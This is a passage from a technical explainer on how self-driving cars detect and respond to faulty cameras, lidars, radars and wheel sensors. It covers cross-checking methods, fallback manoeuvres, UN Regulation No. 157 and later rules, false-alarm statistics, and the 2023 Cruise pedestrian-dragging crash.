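| Class | Example | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | a lidar's laser ages and loses power | distant objects disappear |
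| Environmental | mud covers part of a lidar's window | one patch of the view is blank |
| Calibration | vibration turns a camera on its mount | every object shifts to one side |
| Software | a camera's driver program crashes | the last image repeats |
| Combined | moisture enters through a cracked lens and condenses | the distortion keeps changing |

These classes of fault need different checks. A crashed driver program is easiest to detect from the data stream, because the timestamps stop advancing. Ageing and dirt require a measure of each sensor's health, such as the number of distant points a lidar normally records. A turned camera still delivers sharp, plausible images, so finding the error requires comparing them with something outside the camera. Combined faults are the hardest to recognise, because their symptoms can look like an ordinary cluttered scene.

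The Milan team also released software with 94 routines that imitate these faults in recorded sensor data. Of these, 41 are for cameras, 27 for lidars and 26 for radars. Faults that vary in strength have four levels of severity, and each fault lasts for several consecutive frames. The software labels every altered frame, so engineers can measure how many faults a check finds and how quickly. One routine delivers camera images up to eight frames late. At ten images a second, the longest delay is 0.8 seconds, in which a car at 25 m/s travels 20 m.

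The routines imitate the symptoms of sensor faults without simulating the physics that causes them, and Possenti and colleagues have not yet calibrated the severity levels against damaged sensors. A check that finds 90% of the simulated faults may therefore find a different share of real faults on the road. The radar routines work on scans without Doppler measurements, so they cannot be used to test the radar speed estimate described earlier. Tian, Ding and colleagues inject camera and lidar faults into a complete driving system in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025).

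### Comparing lists of objects

Suppose the software wants to check a camera against a lidar. It can compare the objects they detect in six steps.

1. List the objects. For each sensor, record the position and type of every detected object and the time of the measurement.
2. Bring both lists to the same moment. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a parked car 4 m to the right and 10 m ahead moves 93 pixels across the image in a tenth of a second at 25 m/s.
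3. Project the lidar's objects into the camera image. An object $X$ metres to the right of the camera and $Z$ metres ahead should appear at column $u = u_0 + fX/Z$, where $u_0$ is the middle column and $f$ the focal length in pixels. An object 2 m to the right and 40 m ahead appears 35 pixels right of the middle.
4. Match the lists. Pair each projected object with the nearest camera object, provided that the two lie within a set distance, such as 20 pixels.
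5. Set aside the objects that the other sensor could not have detected.
6. Count the unmatched objects that remain.

The fifth step prevents many false alarms. In the simulated car that Antonante and colleagues used, the front camera has a field of view of 50°, so it can't see a vehicle 30° to the side that the lidar can detect. Objects can also be too far away for one of the sensors, or hidden from it by a lorry. The software should work out which objects to exclude from the sensor's design and position, not from its recent results. If it learned where the camera usually detects objects, it would gradually start to exclude any area blocked by mud on the lens, and so miss the fault.

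A single unmatched object is weak evidence of a fault, because even good detection software misses some objects. Suppose a healthy camera misses 5% of the vehicles it should detect. Out of 200 vehicles, it would miss about 10, with a standard deviation of about 3. It would be very unlikely to miss 40 by chance. The software should count each vehicle only once, because a camera that misses a vehicle in one image will probably miss it in the next.

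Sensors can also disagree about an object they have both detected. Antonante's 2022 system has 18 tests covering six pairs of outputs, with separate tests for missing, misplaced and misclassified objects. Any of these disagreements can occur even when both sensors work. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded* describes image-recognition software that mistook pictures of cyclists on the back of a van for real cyclists. A lidar would measure a flat surface there, which would conflict with the software's result, but replacing the camera would not help because the error is in the software.

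US patent 11,518,395, *Cross-validating sensors of an autonomous vehicle* (2022), describes one way to turn such a comparison into a fault check. The software identifies an object in the lidar data and calculates its speed, then does the same with data from a camera or radar. In one version, it counts a lidar failure whenever the two speeds differ by more than a threshold, and the car displays an error message when the count reaches a set number. Another version asks a human to take control, which requires someone ready to drive.

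The patent allows speeds to be measured relative to the car or to a map. To convert a speed relative to the car into a speed over the ground, the software must add the car's own speed. An error in the car's speed cancels out if the software adds the same value to both sensors' measurements, so a faulty wheel sensor would not make the lidar appear faulty.

The patent also shows why sensor range matters. Its example car has a roof lidar that covers all directions to about 50–80 m and a front lidar that reaches about 150 m within a 30° angle. A lorry 120 m ahead should appear in the front lidar's data but not in the roof lidar's. The idea dates back to at least September 2012, when Google filed the application that led to an earlier patent of the same name, by Zhu, Dolgov and Urmson (2017). Neither patent is evidence that the design works well or that any car uses it.

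### Finding a sensor that has turned

Knocks, vibration and temperature changes can turn a sensor slightly on its mount. At a distance $D$, a turn of $\alpha$ shifts an object sideways by

$$e = D\tan\alpha$$

A sensor that has turned by 1° misplaces objects by 0.17 m at 10 m, 0.87 m at 50 m and 1.75 m at 100 m. If the lanes are 3.5 m wide, an error of 1.75 m makes a vehicle in the middle of its lane appear to be on the line, so the software cannot tell which lane it is in. *FlowCalib* (Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp, 2026) describes a similar case with a vehicle about 100 m ahead. The car may overlook a vehicle in its own lane or brake unnecessarily for one in the next.

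Counting unmatched objects can miss this fault. With a focal length of 700 pixels, a 1° turn shifts objects near the middle of the image by about 12 pixels, so most pairs still match within the 20-pixel limit. The average shift is a better test. If the two positions in each pair differ randomly by about 8 pixels, the average over 100 independent pairs has a standard deviation of only 0.8 pixels. A 12-pixel shift is then obvious, but the 1.2-pixel shift caused by a 0.1° turn is not.

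Edges allow a finer comparison than whole objects. At the side of a lamp post, the lidar's distance may jump from 20 m to 60 m, while the camera image changes from the colour of the post to that of the wall behind it. If the two sensors are aligned, the jumps in distance fall on edges in the image. Software can test this by slightly shifting and rotating the lidar points. If many of these changes improve the fit, the stored alignment is probably wrong. *Cal or No Cal?* (Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues, 2025) credits Levinson and Thrun with pioneering this test.

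*Cal or No Cal?* replaces the hand-written edge test with a neural network. The network learns to distinguish matching from mismatched pairs of camera and lidar data, and outputs either "calibrated" or "miscalibrated". It was trained on KITTI data with artificial errors added to the alignment. The network runs six times as fast as existing methods and is 42% smaller, partly because it does not calculate the correction. An earlier network, in *Cross-Modal Matching CNN for Autonomous Driving Sensor Data Monitoring*, also uses the overlap between different sensors' views to detect faults.

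A yes-or-no verdict is also useful when a mismatch has a cause other than sensor movement. If the camera's stored focal length is wrong, a program that assumes the sensors have moved may adjust their stored positions and add a second error. The 2025 network can still detect the mismatch, although it does not identify the cause.

Comparing edges shows that the camera and lidar no longer line up, but not which one has turned. According to *FlowCalib*, recalibration programs are generally trained to correct the lidar. If the camera has turned by 1°, such a program turns the lidar data by 1° to match. The edge test then passes even though the data from both sensors are wrong.

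*FlowCalib* tested four object-detection networks that combine camera and lidar data. Turning the lidar by 3° creates exactly the same mismatch as turning the camera by 3° the other way, but the networks' performance fell mainly when the lidar had turned, because they rely on it to locate objects. Correcting a healthy lidar to match a turned camera could therefore do more harm than leaving the mismatch alone.

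The car's motion can show which sensor has turned. When a car drives straight, fixed objects should move straight backwards in the data of every correctly aligned sensor. If the lidar has turned by 1°, objects in its data also seem to drift sideways, by 22 cm in half a second at 25 m/s. Software can calculate the direction of travel once from the camera images and once from the lidar scans, then compare each result with the direction the car is pointing. *Validating Vehicle Sensor Calibration*, a patent application by Platinsky, Zhang and colleagues, also uses data that two sensors record during the same period of driving.

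*FlowCalib* needs only lidar data. It removes the ground and moving objects, then estimates how each remaining point moves between scans. A rotated lidar produces a pattern in this motion, and a neural network uses that pattern to detect whether the lidar is misaligned and about which axes. The researchers tested it on nuScenes, a public collection of drives, after adding errors of 0.5° to 5°. Smaller errors can still matter, since 0.4° shifts the measured position of an object 100 m away by 0.7 m.

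They also removed moving objects using the dataset's labels, which a car on the road does not have. The car would need its own detection software to find the moving objects, and that software might depend on the same misaligned lidar.

### Comparing the sensors with a map

A detailed map provides a reference that stays fixed even if a sensor moves. The software uses the car's position and heading to predict where mapped objects, such as lamp posts, signs and kerbs, should appear in each sensor's data. It then compares the prediction with what the sensor detects.

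The pattern of errors helps identify the cause. If the car's estimated position is 0.5 m too far to the left, nearby and distant posts all appear 0.5 m out of place. If a loose mount has let a sensor turn, that sensor's errors grow with distance. A mistake in the car's estimated heading has the same effect, but on every sensor.

If the lidar and radar detect a mapped sign but the camera repeatedly misses signs in that part of its view, dirt on the lens is a likely explanation. If no sensor detects the sign, probably either the sign is gone or the software's estimate of the car's position is wrong.

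Roadworks can make many mapped objects wrong at once, because workers remove signs, put up barriers and move lanes. Readings from healthy sensors then match one another but not the map, so the software should check for a map error before it treats the sensors as faulty. A Waymo patent that PatentPC describes uses laser data from a car's route to assess whether a map is still valid. Until someone updates the map, the car can skip sensor checks on the affected stretch and resume them on the next one. It should not count the missing signs towards a sensor's failure total.

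The check can also become circular. Many cars find their heading by fitting lidar data to the map. If the lidar has turned by 1° on its mount, the fitted heading is also wrong by 1°. The lidar data then match the map, while the correctly aligned camera appears to have turned. To avoid this, the software should calculate the heading without the sensor it is testing, for example from the camera and satellite signals.

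### Radar as the reference

One way to decide which sensor is wrong is to choose one sensor as the reference in advance. In *A Hybrid Fault Diagnosis Method for Autonomous Driving Sensing Systems*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used radar as the reference and tested the camera and lidar against it.

Their software groups nearby radar echoes into objects and projects these and the lidar objects into the camera image. It then measures how far the camera and lidar objects lie from the radar objects. For the camera, a deviation of at least 30% counts as a fault and one below 10% as normal. For the lidar, the limits are 15% and 5%. The limits are wide because the software compares the latest available results without waiting for slower detection programs.

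When this check finds a fault, another program identifies its type. It measures the complexity of the camera and lidar data by calculating their entropy, which in its basic form is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the data with value $k$. An image in which every pixel has the same brightness has an entropy of 0, and one in which 256 brightness levels are equally common has an entropy of 8 bits. Jin and colleagues use a more elaborate version that also takes account of neighbouring pixels. Random noise usually raises the entropy, while a repeated frame keeps it constant. A small neural network uses the changes over time to distinguish 12 types of fault, of which seven affect only the lidar, three affect only the camera and two are misalignments in space or time.

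| Measure | Recorded drives | Real car |
|---|---|---|
| Fault detection accuracy | 96.93% | 95.33% |
| Average detection time | 0.81 s | 0.87 s |
| Fault diagnosis accuracy | 90.12% | 82.89% |
| Average diagnosis time | 1.28 s | 1.36 s |

The researchers reported no false alarms in runs without faults, but their test on recorded drives covered only 26 segments, far too little driving to establish a rate such as one false alarm in 1,000 hours. In the test with a real car, the faults were also artificial, and the car drove only on a university campus.

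The article reports that the program made no wrong diagnoses on the recorded drives, but also gives accuracies of about 90%, apparently based on the probabilities that the network assigned to its answers. The 90.12% figure therefore seems to measure the network's average confidence, not the share of correct diagnoses.

The main objection to the method is that radar can fail too. Jin and colleagues assumed that the radar data were entirely accurate, but acknowledged that a practical system would have to allow for radar's weaknesses. Murtala, Lee and colleagues (2025) simulated noise, delays and other faults in a radar's waveform generator, transmitter and receiver, and found that these can distort the signal and the measured distances. If a knock turned the radar by 1°, the objects detected by the camera and lidar would both appear out of place, and the software could report a misalignment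 between two working sensors.

Comparing the camera directly with the lidar would complete the three pairs needed to identify a single faulty sensor. Jin's software already places objects from both sensors in the same image, so the comparison would need little extra calculation.

A statistical model can also estimate every sensor's reliability without choosing a reference. Kryda, Berk and colleagues (2021), in *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth*, used object data from five sensors with overlapping views and inferred each sensor's reliability from the pattern of agreement among them. The estimates had the same order of magnitude as values based on labelled data but did not match them exactly. That might be enough to distinguish a sensor that misses 10% of objects from one that misses 1%, but probably not to detect a gradual rise from 1% to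 2%.

### Tolerating a fault and naming it

Most self-driving cars already combine their sensors' data into one description of the surroundings, a process called sensor fusion. Good fusion software can give less weight to a camera in fog and keep detecting vehicles with radar. Fault diagnosis aims to determine whether the camera has a problem and whether the cause is fog, dirt or a broken lens, which fusion software does not necessarily report.

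Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, can hide the failure of one of them. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 100, and their misses are independent. Both will miss the same pedestrian one time in 10,000. If the camera fails and the fusion software relies on the lidar alone, the car misses one pedestrian in 100. It may drive for weeks without an obvious problem, although it is now 100 times as likely to miss a pedestrian.

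Fusion also cannot tolerate every fault. Yu (2023), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, found that most of the tested methods developed using only clean data tended to fail when the lidar data were disrupted. A sensor rotated out of alignment is a particular problem because its data look normal. If the lidar places a vehicle 0.87 m too far to the left and the camera places it correctly, averaging the two positions still leaves an error of 0.44 m. Giving more weight to the sharper data does not help, since a misaligned lidar can produce data as sharp as an aligned one.

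Diagnosis alone would be too slow. The system that Jin and colleagues tested on a real car took an average of 1.36 seconds to identify a fault, and a car at 25 m/s travels 34 m in that time. Fusion has to keep the description of the road usable until diagnosis identifies the faulty sensor. The fusion software can then exclude that sensor, and the car can allow for having one fewer source of information.

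## What the car does once a sensor is distrusted

A car that stops relying on a sensor has less information, so it may have to drive differently. In the running example, the car might only need to take its speed from the radar instead of the wheels. If the radar and camera are also suspect, it may have to stop. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the UK standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt at once.

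### From a substitute reading to a stop

The first five responses in the table are ordered roughly from mild to severe. The sixth, handing over to a person, can accompany any of them.

| Response | What must still work | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use another speed estimate | a radar, camera or satellite speed that does not depend on the wheels | one fewer source for finding the next fault |
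| Leave more room | brakes and forward sensing | other drivers move into the gap |
| Slow down | brakes and an upper limit on the true speed | faster traffic comes up from behind |
| Leave the road | steering, and sensing to the front, side and rear | the car changes lanes with reduced information |
| Stop in lane | brakes, and enough steering to stay in lane | a stationary car in moving traffic |
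| Hand over to a person | a person who is ready, and a car that can drive on safely until then | a delay of several seconds |

Using other sensors in place of the distrusted one disturbs the trip least. With the wheel sensors excluded, the radar and camera in the example give a weighted average of 25.0 m/s, so the car can keep driving. But the anti-lock brakes need the speed of each wheel, which a radar cannot measure. If the brake controller has switched off its anti-lock function, hard braking may lock the wheels, so the software should plan for gentler braking. From 25 m/s, the car stops in 52 m when braking at 6 m/s², but needs 62.5 m at 5 m/s². The car also has only two speed estimates left, too few to identify the faulty one if they differ.

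Slowing down helps even when the speed reading is wrong by a fixed percentage. If the wheel sensors read 20% low and the car slows until they read 10 m/s, its true speed is 12.5 m/s, and it can stop in 13 m by braking at 6 m/s². But a reading frozen at 20 m/s stays there however much the car brakes, so the software needs another speed source to determine when to stop braking.

A fault in a forward-looking sensor can also limit the safe speed. The car must be able to stop within the distance $d$ at which it still detects obstacles reliably:

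$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $t$ is the delay before the brakes act. With a delay of one second and braking at 5 m/s², reducing the range from 60 m to 30 m lowers the allowed speed from 20 m/s to 13 m/s. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies a similar principle to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads while a driver stays available. It ties their maximum speed to the current capability of the sensors and to the weather.

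Leaving the road requires more from the sensors than any other response, because the car has to find a gap beside it and a place to stop. The United Nations rule allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during its final stopping manoeuvre. The system must normally wait three seconds before starting that lane change, but it can start earlier if, for example, the hard shoulder is about to end.

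If the car can't change lanes safely, it stops in its own lane. The regulation calls for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s², except for very short periods or after a severe failure. At that limit, a car travelling at 25 m/s takes 6.3 seconds and 78 m to stop. Software using the wheel reading of 20 m/s would calculate 5 seconds and 50 m. The car also needs a reliable sign that it has stopped before it applies the parking brake, since a passive wheel sensor may read zero while the car is still rolling.

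Handing over to a driver takes the longest. Under Regulation No. 157, the system must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects a relevant failure, and strengthen the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it starts the stopping manoeuvre. At a steady 25 m/s, the car covers 250 m in that time and another 78 m while braking. The car must therefore drive safely with the fault for at least 16 seconds, including the braking.

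The system can skip the wait after a severe failure. A single sensor failure counts as severe only when something else also affects safe operation, so one broken wheel sensor would normally lead to a handover request, not an immediate stop.

A robotaxi without a driver may be able to contact a remote operator instead. A UK paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance, in which a person gives the car information while it keeps driving itself. A remote assistant might confirm that the hard shoulder is clear, but the car still has to measure its own speed.

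### Planning for both speeds

Before the software knows which sensor is wrong, it can treat the true speed as unknown between 20 and 25 m/s. For braking, it should plan for 25 m/s, which means starting to brake 52 m before the stationary lorry instead of 33 m. If the true speed turns out to be 20 m/s, the car can stop in that distance by decelerating at only 3.8 m/s², so the caution just makes it brake earlier and more gently.

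The software should assume the lower speed when the car has to get out of another vehicle's way. Suppose the car needs to cover 100 m to finish overtaking. This takes 4 seconds at 25 m/s and 5 seconds at 20 m/s, and an oncoming vehicle doing 25 m/s travels another 25 m in the extra second.

The same applies to a lane change in front of faster traffic. When the system detects no vehicle in the lane it is about to enter, Regulation No. 157 requires it to assume that one is approaching at the edge of its rear detection range. On an ordinary lane, the assumed speed is the speed limit plus 30 km/h, up to 160 km/h. If the limit is 100 km/h, the assumed speed is 36 m/s. Braking at the 3.7 m/s² that the regulation allows for in an emergency lane change, the other driver needs 17 m of gap to slow to the speed of a car doing 25 m/s, and 35 m for one doing 20 m/s. These distances exclude the driver's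 reaction time and the gap that must remain.

Assuming too high a speed can also make the car drive too slowly. If the car is moving at 20 m/s but the software puts its speed at 25 and tries to slow it to 20, it could end up at 15 or 16 m/s. A driver behind it at 25 m/s would then be closing at 9–10 m/s.

The software should therefore keep both limits and use the worse one in each calculation. It should also widen the range to allow for ordinary measurement errors. If the true speed could be 26 m/s, for example, the stopping distance rises to 56 m.

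### How long the car has

ISO 26262 calls the time available to deal with a fault the fault-tolerant time interval. It is the shortest time from the fault's occurrence to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. Detection, attribution and reaction together must take less than this:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{attribute}} + t_{\text{react}} < T_{\text{fault-tolerant}}$$

Suppose the wheel reading drops to 20 m/s when the stationary lorry is 100 m ahead. To stop at 6 m/s², the car must start braking 52 m before the lorry, so it has 48 m, or 1.9 seconds, before it must brake. If it needs 0.2 seconds to detect the disagreement, 0.5 to identify the wheels as the source and 0.3 to recalculate and build up brake pressure, it travels 25 m in that one second. It then starts braking with 23 m to spare.

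If the whole process takes one second longer than the 1.9 seconds available, the car starts braking only 27 m before the lorry. Braking at 6 m/s², it hits the lorry at 17 m/s (62 km/h). On a dry road, harder braking could make up for only some of the delay, because stopping from 25 m/s in 27 m would require a deceleration of about 11.5 m/s².

The time limit has to cover the worst situation in the safety analysis, because a designer can't set a new one for each lorry. It also depends on what uses the signal. The 150–250 milliseconds that Becker and colleagues gave for brake components may be right for a wheel signal that controls the anti-lock brakes. A longer delay is acceptable for a speed signal that the software uses only to plan a route or a gentle stop.

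Attribution (working out which sensor is wrong) is the easiest step to postpone until after the car has started to respond. As soon as the residual exceeds the threshold, the software can plan with the worse of the two speeds and leave more room. The urgent part then takes only 0.5 seconds in the example.

Pulling over can take much longer than the fault-tolerant interval. ISO 26262 allows for this through emergency operation, in which a system keeps working for a limited time after a fault until it reaches a safe state. The designer has to show that the remaining system is safe enough for that long.

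### Letting a sensor back in

A sensor that disagrees briefly may still be working properly, so excluding it permanently would discard useful information. But readmitting it at the first good reading can make the car switch repeatedly between using and ignoring it.

Suppose the car is moving at 25 m/s, the wheel sensors measure about 22 m/s, and the software excludes them whenever the residual exceeds 3.0 m/s. Random errors would put about half the comparisons above that limit. At ten independent comparisons a second, the software would switch between using and excluding the wheel sensors about five times a second. If it used the wheel speed whenever the sensors passed the check, the car's measured speed would keep jumping between 22 and 25 m/s. A car set to hold 23.5 m/s would alternately accelerate and brake.

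The usual way to stop a sensor from being repeatedly excluded and readmitted is hysteresis, which means setting a stricter limit for readmission than for exclusion. The rule also needs a waiting period. One version excludes the sensor when its residual reaches 3.0 m/s in either direction and readmits it only when the average residual over ten seconds is between -0.5 and 0.5 m/s.

Checking the ten-second average works better here than limiting every reading. With the typical errors used earlier, a sound sensor has about a 1 in 700 chance of staying within 1.0 m/s for 100 independent comparisons in a row. The ten-second average has a standard deviation of about 0.24 m/s even if successive errors have a correlation of 0.9, so a sound sensor passes about 97% of the time, while one that reads 2 m/s too low almost never does.

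A faulty speed sensor can still agree with other estimates for ten seconds if the car's speed hardly changes. A reading frozen at 20 m/s is correct whenever the car is moving at 20 m/s. A reading that is always 20% low is off by only 0.4 m/s when the car is moving at 2 m/s, so it would pass in a traffic jam. Before trusting the sensor again, the software should wait until it has tracked a clear change in the car's speed, including some time at normal road speed. The software also has to compare the sensor with estimates that don't use it.

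How soon the car should use a sensor again depends on what went wrong. Wheel slip may end within seconds, while a broken toothed ring has to be repaired in a workshop. A loose connector is harder to handle because it may pass every test until the next bump. The software can count how often it excludes a sensor and, after, say, three exclusions on one trip, keep it out until someone inspects it. When a sensor returns, the software can blend its reading in over a second or so to avoid a sudden jump in the measured speed.

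Regulation No. 157 sets stricter rules for the whole driving system than for single sensors. Once the system completes a stopping manoeuvre, the driver can reactivate it only after restarting the vehicle, and only if the self-check succeeds and no relevant failure is present. A restart doesn't repair a loose connector, so the car should keep its fault record when the power goes off.

### What the rules and standards require

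Regulation No. 157 requires the system to check itself for failures and confirm its performance "at all times". One example the regulation gives is confirming that, since the vehicle started, the system has detected at least one object at or beyond its declared range. If a failure prevents the system from meeting the regulation's requirements, the system must "immediately initiate a transition demand upon detection". A fault that the self-check misses does not trigger this demand.

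The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and the United Nations treaty register lists 57 parties to it. It is written for cars with a driver present, so it does not specify what a robotaxi should do.

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted newer rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two texts with different legal routes.

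The first is UN Regulation No. 185, which was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties to the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The second is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which falls under an agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start a national process for adopting some or all of such a regulation, but can report that it is unable to. NHTSA is separately updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and is accepting public comments until July 2027.

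Neither approach prescribes a particular speed check. The law firm Sidley found that the draft global regulation set qualitative requirements, without numerical performance limits or any mandatory technology. Manufacturers must justify their own design in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment that delegates considered in June 2026. Under it, a system's description would cover how the system responds to failures, including redundancy, different types of equipment and the removal of driving functions.

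The new texts call the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition". According to draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition but not how. The vehicle should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on. It might stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and on which of its systems still work.

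Some systems under the new rules rely on a person who can take over. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed a clarification for these systems, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. If too little time remains for a safe handover, the car would have to bring itself to a stop instead of giving control to an unprepared person.

Two voluntary standards cover parts of the engineering. ISO 21448 requires developers to look for conditions that can make a system behave dangerously even when nothing in it is broken, such as low sun for a camera, and to reduce the risk, for example by restricting where or how fast the car drives. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that covers fault detection and operation with reduced capability, among other things. It does not set a fixed response to a failed wheel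 sensor. The two standards therefore largely leave it to the manufacturer to choose whether the car continues, pulls over or stops, and to justify that choice.

Robotaxi operators publish only outlines of how their cars respond to faults. Waymo's 2021 safety report described backup steering, braking and power, and a second computer that could bring the car to a safe stop if the main one failed. Two inertial systems checked each other, and either could take over if the other developed a fault. The car's response to a problem depended on the road, the traffic and the extent of the failure. The sixth-generation sensor set that Waymo announced in 2024 has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars with overlapping views. These descriptions show that the company builds in spare equipment, but the number of sensors doesn't show how often the system misses a fault or how long it takes to detect one.

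### Whether stopping is the safest choice

Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that a "minimal risk condition" is not necessarily the safest option, despite its name. SAE J3016 defines the term as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and states that safety is outside the document's scope. A car that stops just beyond a blind bend could satisfy the definition.

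On a motorway, following drivers can need much more room to avoid hitting a faulty car that has stopped in lane than one that continues slowly. A driver approaching a stationary car at 30 m/s, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², needs 120 m to stop. If the faulty car instead continues at 15 m/s, the driver needs a gap of only about 41 m to slow to its speed. If the radar and camera still work, driving at that speed to an exit 1 km away may be safer than stopping in lane, but the drive takes 67 seconds, during which another sensor could fail.

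Stopping the car is a good response when it has lost most of its forward sensing, but the case is much weaker for a single wheel-speed fault that the radar and camera have both identified. The usual argument for stopping is that a stopped car is at least predictable. A wrong speed reading can no longer make it run into anything, and other drivers already know how to deal with a breakdown. Engineers can also test one stopping manoeuvre far more thoroughly than every way of driving on with some sensors missing.

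Pulling over is not always better than stopping in lane. In a 2023 crash, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. Koopman, writing about the crash, argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for remote help before it moves again. He suggests that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged designs that clear the lane quickly, and cites a newspaper report of a long line of stopped Cruise cars clogging streets in San Francisco.

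Better records of where cars stop, and what happens next, would help to settle such choices. In April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering organisation SAE pointed out that the UN text did not require manufacturers to report a successful stop in an unsafe location, and did not define an unsafe location. By July, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group had agreed to study stops whose location might have contributed to a later collision.

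## When a sound sensor is declared faulty

A check that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a car's wheel sensors develop a real fault once in 100,000 hours of driving, and the check raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. In 100,000 hours, the car gets one real alarm and about 100 false ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. In general, the share of real alarms is

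$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{p f}{p f + a}$$

where $f$ is the number of real faults per hour, $p$ the share of them that the check detects, and $a$ the number of false alarms per hour. The result here is 1% even if the check detects every fault, so only a reduction in false alarms can improve it much. With one false alarm in 100,000 hours, half the alarms would be real, though a higher threshold alone may not achieve that because of the rare large errors described earlier.

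A fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving ten hours a day, produces ten false alarms a day and one real alarm every ten days. Someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99% of the time but would miss every real fault. If every alarm sends a car to a workshop for inspection, mechanics will usually find nothing wrong and may start replacing working sensors just in case.

A second alarm from the same car is much stronger evidence. A permanent fault will almost certainly trigger another alarm within the next ten hours of driving, while the chance of an unrelated false alarm in that time is only 1%. After two alarms, the odds of a real fault are about even. It makes sense to wait for a second alarm before sending the car to a workshop, but not before braking. These odds also hold only if false alarms are independent, and a camera with the wrong distance scale can cause the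 same false alarm all day.

The odds that an alarm is real also depend on driving conditions. Suppose 90 of the 100 false alarms come from the 5% of driving time that the car spends in dense traffic, on slippery roads or braking hard. If real faults are equally likely at any time, false alarms in those conditions outnumber real ones 1,800 to one. During the rest of the driving time, about 9% of alarms are real.

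Whether the car should act on an alarm that is probably false depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If one alarm in a hundred is real, responding to all of them is worthwhile only when ignoring a real fault does more than about 100 times as much harm as a needless response. Leaving more room ahead is probably safe enough to be worthwhile, but an emergency stop on a motorway may not be.

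### Why working sensors disagree

A working wheel sensor can look faulty for several reasons. The table gives examples for a car travelling at 25 m/s and shows what these false alarms tend to have in common.

| Cause | Example | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong distance scale | luggage lowers the camera by 10 cm, so its speed estimate is 1.8 m/s too high | one car, on every road, with an error that grows with speed |
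| Moving objects taken for fixed ones | oncoming traffic at 5 m/s makes the camera and radar estimate 30 m/s | many cars, in dense traffic |
| Wheel slip | the tyres slip by 20% under braking, so the wheels indicate 20 m/s | slippery roads and hard braking, until the tyres grip again |
| Badly aligned clocks | the camera's speed is 0.3 seconds old while the car brakes at 6 m/s², a difference of 1.8 m/s | only when speed changes, and in opposite directions for braking and accelerating |
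| Stale map | a diversion adds 50 m to a mapped distance of 1,000 m, so the wheels seem to read 1.2 m/s too high | many cars, at the same place |

These patterns are easier to see across a fleet than in one car. If a dozen cars report faulty wheel sensors on the same kilometre of road in one day, an outdated map is much more likely than a dozen broken sensors. A single car can't make this comparison and may have to respond within seconds.

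When the wheels slip, the software correctly stops using the speed calculated from them, but it also reports a broken sensor even though the sensor is working. A crash in San Francisco shows why identifying the cause of a problem can matter as much as detecting it.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 m (20 feet). Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned, a legal investigation by Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent relied on data that Cruise supplied, and the public version of its report has many redactions.

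At 9:29 p.m., the empty taxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both accelerated towards a pedestrian crossing on the far side of the junction. A woman walked onto the crossing against the signal, passed in front of the taxi and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her into the taxi's path, and then fled.

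The times below count from the moment the taxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman steps onto the crossing |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 9.7 m/s |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the taxi's lane, 6.6 m before the point of impact |
| −0.25 s | The taxi begins to brake and steer, at 8.5 m/s |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 8.3 m/s |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her, and the anti-lock brakes act |
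| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts moving again, later reaching 3.4 m/s |
| 3.8 s | Traction control acts |
| 5.8 s | A difference between the wheel readings puts the taxi into a degraded state |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

Exponent calculated that the taxi would have had to start braking by the moment she landed in its lane to avoid her completely. It judged that a human driver probably could not have reacted in time either, but that an attentive one would have investigated after the impact before driving on.

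The taxi restarted because its software wrongly recorded a side impact. Just before the impact, the lidars that supported collision detection detected only the woman's raised leg, and the software mistakenly placed her beside the car. The taxi would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a pedestrian, but it responded to the supposed side impact by trying to pull over.

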